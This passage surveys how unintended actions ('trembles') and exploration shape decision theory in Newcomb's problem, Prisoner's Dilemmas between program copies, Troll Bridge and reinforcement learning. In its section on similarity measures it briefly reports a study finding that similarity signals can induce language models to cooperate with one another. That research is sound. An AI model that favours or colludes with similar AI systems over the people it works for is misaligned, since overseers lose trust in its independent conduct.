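If the agent intends to take both boxes and does so, it gets $1,000. If it takes only the opaque box by mistake, that box is full only if the predictor foresaw the mistake. This happens with probability q, so the expected payoff is $1,000,000 · q, and taking one box is better when q is above 0.001.

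If the agent intends to take one box and does so, it gets $1,000,000. If it takes both by mistake, it gets $1,000 if the predictor foresaw the mistake and $1,001,000 if not. The average payoff from the mistake is therefore $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 · q, where q is the probability that the predictor foresaw it. Taking one box is again better exactly when q is above 0.001.

These values don't depend on ε, so they also hold in the limit. A policy is self-consistent here if its intended action has the highest conditional expected payoff in the limit. One-boxing is self-consistent when q is at least 0.001, and two-boxing when q is at most 0.001.

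The predictor's track record may not be enough to determine q. Its overall error rate is ε(1 − q), which goes to 0 for every q, so a predictor can be right almost every time without ever foreseeing a tremble. This is easy to miss because the usual statement of the problem assumes that the prediction is equally accurate for people who take one box and people who take two. For an agent that intends to take both, the accuracy is 1 if it takes both and q if it takes one, so equal accuracy means q = 1.

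*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) argues that the right choice depends on how the predictor works. A realistic predictor would exploit statistical patterns among people, and Neal thinks participants should then take both boxes, even if the predictions are good enough for EDT to recommend taking one. A nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts. If such a simulation is conscious, participants can't tell whether they are the real person or the simulation, and a simulation's choice to take one box causes the predictor to fill it. For someone who cares about the real person's money and has a probability t of being the simulation, taking one box gains $1,000,000 · t and gives up $1,000 · (1 − t), so even CDT recommends it when t is above about 0.001. If the simulations are unreliable and the predictor runs several, Neal shows that choosing at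 random may be best.

But simulating the agent's reasoning doesn't guarantee a high q. If a cosmic ray causes the tremble after the prediction, even a perfect simulation misses it.

### A Prisoner's Dilemma between copies

Two copies of a program each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other copy chooses, a copy gets more by defecting, so causal decision theory (CDT) recommends defecting.

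Suppose each copy trembles with probability ε. With probability ρ, the two copies share a single source of trembles, so both tremble or neither does. Otherwise their trembles are independent. When one copy trembles, the probability that the other also trembles is ρ + (1 − ρ)ε, which tends to ρ as ε goes to 0.

If the program intends to cooperate, cooperating is worth 3 in the limit. A copy that defects by mistake gets 1 if the other copy also trembles and 5 if it doesn't, for an average of 5 − 4ρ, so cooperation is self-consistent when ρ is at least 1/2. If the program intends to defect, defecting is worth 1 and cooperating by mistake is worth 3ρ, so defection is self-consistent when ρ is at most 1/3.

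| ρ | Defecting, if the program intends to cooperate (cooperating pays 3) | Cooperating, if the program intends to defect (defecting pays 1) | Self-consistent policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | defect |
| 0.4 | 3.4 | 1.2 | neither |
| 0.6 | 2.6 | 1.8 | cooperate |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | cooperate |

When ρ is between 1/3 and 1/2, each deterministic policy makes the other action look better, so only a random policy can be self-consistent. Suppose the copies cooperate with probability p and share their coin flips with probability ρ, just as they share trembles. The two actions are then equally good when p = (3ρ − 1)/(1 − ρ), which rises from 0 at ρ = 1/3 to 1 at ρ = 1/2.

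The gap arises because defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. With payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 0 instead, defecting gains 1 against a cooperator and 2 against a defector. Cooperation is then self-consistent from 1/3 up and defection up to 1/2, so both are self-consistent between 1/3 and 1/2. In Newcomb's problem the second box adds $1,000 whatever the prediction, so the two thresholds coincide.

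### Equilibria that allow any correlation

Wolfgang Spohn's *Dependency Equilibria* (2007) builds correlated noise into the definition of an equilibrium. Players in a Nash equilibrium choose independently, but Spohn lets their choices depend on each other in order to justify cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player maximizes expected payoff conditional on their own action. Conditioning on an action with probability zero would mean dividing by zero, so the definition uses limits of joint distributions that give every combination of actions a positive probability.

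*Elliptic curves in game theory* (Kidambi, Neuhaus and Portakal, 2025) shows that mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium in every Prisoner's Dilemma. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, giving each of the three other outcomes the same small probability is enough. A defector then meets another defector half of the time (the case ρ = 1/2) and expects (5 + 1)/2 = 3, the same as from cooperating. The paper also proves that every Nash equilibrium of a game with two players and two actions is a dependency equilibrium, so mutual defection is one too. As with trembling-hand perfection, the definition requires only that some noise support an outcome.

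The answer also depends on which limits the definition allows. In *Dependency equilibria*, Portakal and Windisch (2024) discuss a stricter version in which all of a player's actions, including the unused ones, must have the same conditional payoff in the limit. They apply it to a game in which two people want to meet at a concert but prefer different composers. If they meet at the first concert, one player gets 2 and the other gets 1. These payoffs are reversed at the second concert, and both players get 0 if they miss each other. Both meetings are Nash equilibria, but neither satisfies the stricter version, because a player who gets 2 at one concert can expect at most 1 from choosing the other, however the trembles are correlated. The meetings qualify only if the approximating "probabilities" are allowed to be negative or complex.

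One way to narrow the choice is to specify in advance which players' actions may be correlated. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) does this with a graph that links those players.

### A threat that has probability zero

Correlated trembles can also cause problems within a single agent. Jessica Taylor's conditional oracle, which makes an EDT agent take the $10, handles only choices between two actions. Taylor therefore split larger decisions into a series of two-way choices, but later found a counterexample to this construction.

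Suppose the first part of the agent chooses between a payoff of 0 and passing control to the second part, which chooses between 1/2 and 1. The best outcome is 1, but the oracle also permits an agent whose first part always passes control and whose second part always takes 1/2.

One set of trembles that leads to this result has the second part pick 1 with probability ε and the first part take 0 in three quarters of those cases. Picking 1 is then worth only 1/4 on average, so the second part prefers 1/2. The first part takes 0 with a total probability of 3ε/4, and it is right to pass control because that yields about 1/2. In the limit, the first part never takes 0, but the threat that it would do so still keeps the second part from choosing 1.

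Reinhard Selten's trembles are independent, which rules this out. If the first part takes 0 equally often whatever the second part does, picking 1 is clearly better. Taylor's fully mixed distributions allow correlations because both parts use the same random table of answers. She suggested letting the oracle compare more than two options directly, but considered the problem serious when decisions are made in sequence or several players share a goal.

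### Is the noise a device or an assumption?

On one view, the noise only serves to avoid 0/0, like the small number h in the definition of a derivative. The 5-and-10 problem with harmless slips is like a smooth function, where the slope between x and x + h has the same limit however h shrinks to 0. Newcomb's problem and the copies' dilemma are more like |x| at x = 0, where the limit is 1 for positive h and −1 for negative h.

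Others would avoid artificial noise. An agent that hasn't finished thinking doesn't yet know what it will do, and this natural uncertainty might be enough to give every action a value. It would also determine ρ for exact copies. If both copies run the same deterministic computation, any uncertainty about what one will do is also uncertainty about the other, so ρ = 1 and they cooperate. But the uncertainty disappears once the agent can predict its own choice.

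On a third view, the correlation is a belief about the world that an agent has to justify. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent assigns probabilities to entire universes that contain it, and treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do, so it cooperates with an identical copy. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so a prior that favours simple universes makes the agent's policy informative about its surroundings without an extra assumption of similarity. But experience may not correct a correlation that comes from the prior, since the agent never sees the results of actions it doesn't take.

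Measuring how often two agents agree doesn't solve this problem. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals of similarity can induce language models to cooperate. One of its measures is the share of decision-theory questions that two models answer identically, which is about 34 percent for random answers. This share measures ordinary agreement, but ρ concerns rare deviations. Copies that each tremble 1 percent of the time choose the same action at least 98 percent of the time, even if ρ = 0.

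### Learning from exploration

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards, commonly using epsilon-exploration, which means acting at random with a small probability epsilon. What the agent learns from its random actions depends on whether others can foresee them.

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies learners that estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. In its version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability that the agent will take only the opaque box, and puts 10 in that box with the same probability. Taking the other box as well adds 5. An agent that takes only the opaque box 90 percent of the time gets 9 on average when it does so and 14 when it takes both. It therefore learns to take both, and its average reward falls from nearly 10 towards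 5.

This is the case q = 0, since the predictor knows how often the agent explores but not when. Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner keeps exploring and its policy converges, the limiting policy must be ratifiable, meaning that each action it takes is optimal given that policy. Here two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy. If the learner stops exploring, the theorem no longer excludes one-boxing. If the predictor instead predicts every action, including exploratory ones, with a fixed accuracy, the problem becomes an ordinary learning problem, and one-boxing is better when the accuracy is high enough.

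Sometimes there is no limit. In the Death in Damascus problem, you can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death goes to the city where he predicts you will be. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability 1/2. A learner that picks the action with the higher estimate except for rare exploration never follows that policy, so its own policy can't converge.

### Making exploration predictable

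*Predictable Exploration* considers how an agent might learn what happens when it deviates in a way that others can foresee. The proposal concerns logical inductors, which Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues introduced in *Logical Induction* (2016). A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to logical statements, including statements about its own output, and improves those probabilities over time. It works like a market in which simple programs bet on the statements.

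Such a market needs some form of exploration. Suppose the agent chooses by the market's estimate of the payoff given each action, and bets on an action are void if the agent doesn't take it. *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018) explains that a wealthy trader can bet that a good action would turn out badly. The agent then avoids the action, so the trader loses nothing and can repeat the manipulation in the next round. If the agent sometimes takes the action to explore, the trader loses money on those bets.

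Exploring in a pattern that others can work out makes the exploration predictable, but the agent can then work out the pattern too, which makes the value of the other action undefined again.

Early exploration tries to avoid this by using two stages of the market. The early stage makes the decision and can't yet predict the exploration, though other agents that compute for longer can. Because the early stage is also less intelligent, *Predictable Exploration* suggests that it should choose only a policy for responding to what the later stage finds out. It is unclear how early the agent can choose a policy and still choose sensibly.

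Exploring policies instead of actions also helps in games. An agent that predictably cooperates may invite the other player to defect. It could instead explore the policy of cooperating slightly more often than it expects the other player to. If the other player can see this policy, they have a reason to cooperate. But a sophisticated opponent might defect to teach the agent to adopt an even more generous policy.

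### Troll Bridge

A predictor can also punish exploration itself. In Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which presents results by Sam Eisenstat, an agent can cross a bridge for a payoff of 10 or stay where it is for 0. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is −10.

In one version, the agent picks the action with the higher expected payoff, except that it crosses if it assigns probability zero to crossing. This exception is a probabilistic form of Vladimir Slepnev's rule for avoiding spurious proofs. The troll counts the rule as a bad reason to cross. Let S be the sentence "if I cross, I get −10".

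1. Suppose that S has a proof, and that the agent crosses.
2. Given the proof, the agent expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, so it can't have crossed because crossing looked better. It must have crossed under the special rule.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
4. So if S has a proof, S is true. The agent can prove this as well, and by Löb's theorem it can prove S.

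The agent is now certain that crossing leads to an explosion, so it stays where it is. It would also stay if the explosion took away only a millionth of a point, because it isn't weighing a risk against a gain.

The same argument applies to an agent that explores at random, if the troll also counts exploration as a bad reason to cross. Demski writes that a logical inductor might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 in each round, and then find the proof and stop, but he doesn't give the details. Some readers doubt that the argument applies to a logical inductor, since it can cross because its estimate is favourable, without proving anything.

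Without the reasoning about proofs, staying and crossing are both self-consistent policies. If the agent normally stays, it crosses only when it explores, so crossing is worth −10 however rare exploration is. If it normally crosses, it nearly always does so for a good reason, so crossing is worth almost 10. Demski notes that an ordinary reinforcement learner will keep crossing if its initial estimate of the value of crossing is high enough. For an agent that reasons about its own proofs, Löb's theorem rules out crossing, which is the better policy.

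### Choosing policies instead of actions

Other approaches compare whole policies, so they don't need the value of an unintended action. In Newcomb's problem with trembles, an agent that intends to take one box gets about $1,000,000 and one that intends to take both gets about $1,000, for every q in the limit. Two copies of a program get 3 each if both intend to cooperate and 1 each if both intend to defect, for every ρ. The better policy therefore doesn't depend on the choice of noise.

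Updateless decision theory makes decisions from the standpoint of an agent that has not yet made any observations. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study when agents using versions of it would preserve their own way of deciding.

Infra-Bayesianism also evaluates policies, but allows for uncertainty that the agent can't express as probabilities. The agent keeps a set of hypotheses and chooses the policy with the best expected payoff in the worst case. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working reinforcement learner of this kind and tested it on Newcomb's problem, with $10 in the opaque box and $1 in the other. The predictor's accuracy α ranges from 0.5, which is pure guessing, to 1. If the agent takes one box with probability p, its expected payoff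 is

10[(2α − 1)p + 1 − α] + (1 − p).

This rises with p exactly when α is above 0.55, and in simulations the agent took one box above that accuracy and two below it. Like the predictor in Bell and colleagues' example, this predictor responds to the policy but can't foresee the outcome of a random choice. The learners in that example end up taking two boxes because they compare actions under their current policy.

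Caution lowered the infra-Bayesian agent's score in another test, where one of two options could carry a hidden risk of catastrophe. When only 1 percent of the simulated worlds were risky, the agent typically fell about 40 points short of the best policy, compared with 0.4 points for a Bayesian agent with accurate beliefs.

In the Newcomb test, Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. An agent that chooses between policies still has to know how others would respond to the ones it doesn't adopt. If the other player is an exact copy, its policy changes too, because both run the same program. If the other player is only similar, the agent needs the probability r that the other player's policy would change along with its own. Switching from cooperation to defection then has an expected payoff of 5 − 4r, and switching from defection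 to cooperation has an expected payoff of 3r. Comparing these with the payoffs for not switching gives the same thresholds as before, 1/2 and 1/3, with r in place of ρ.
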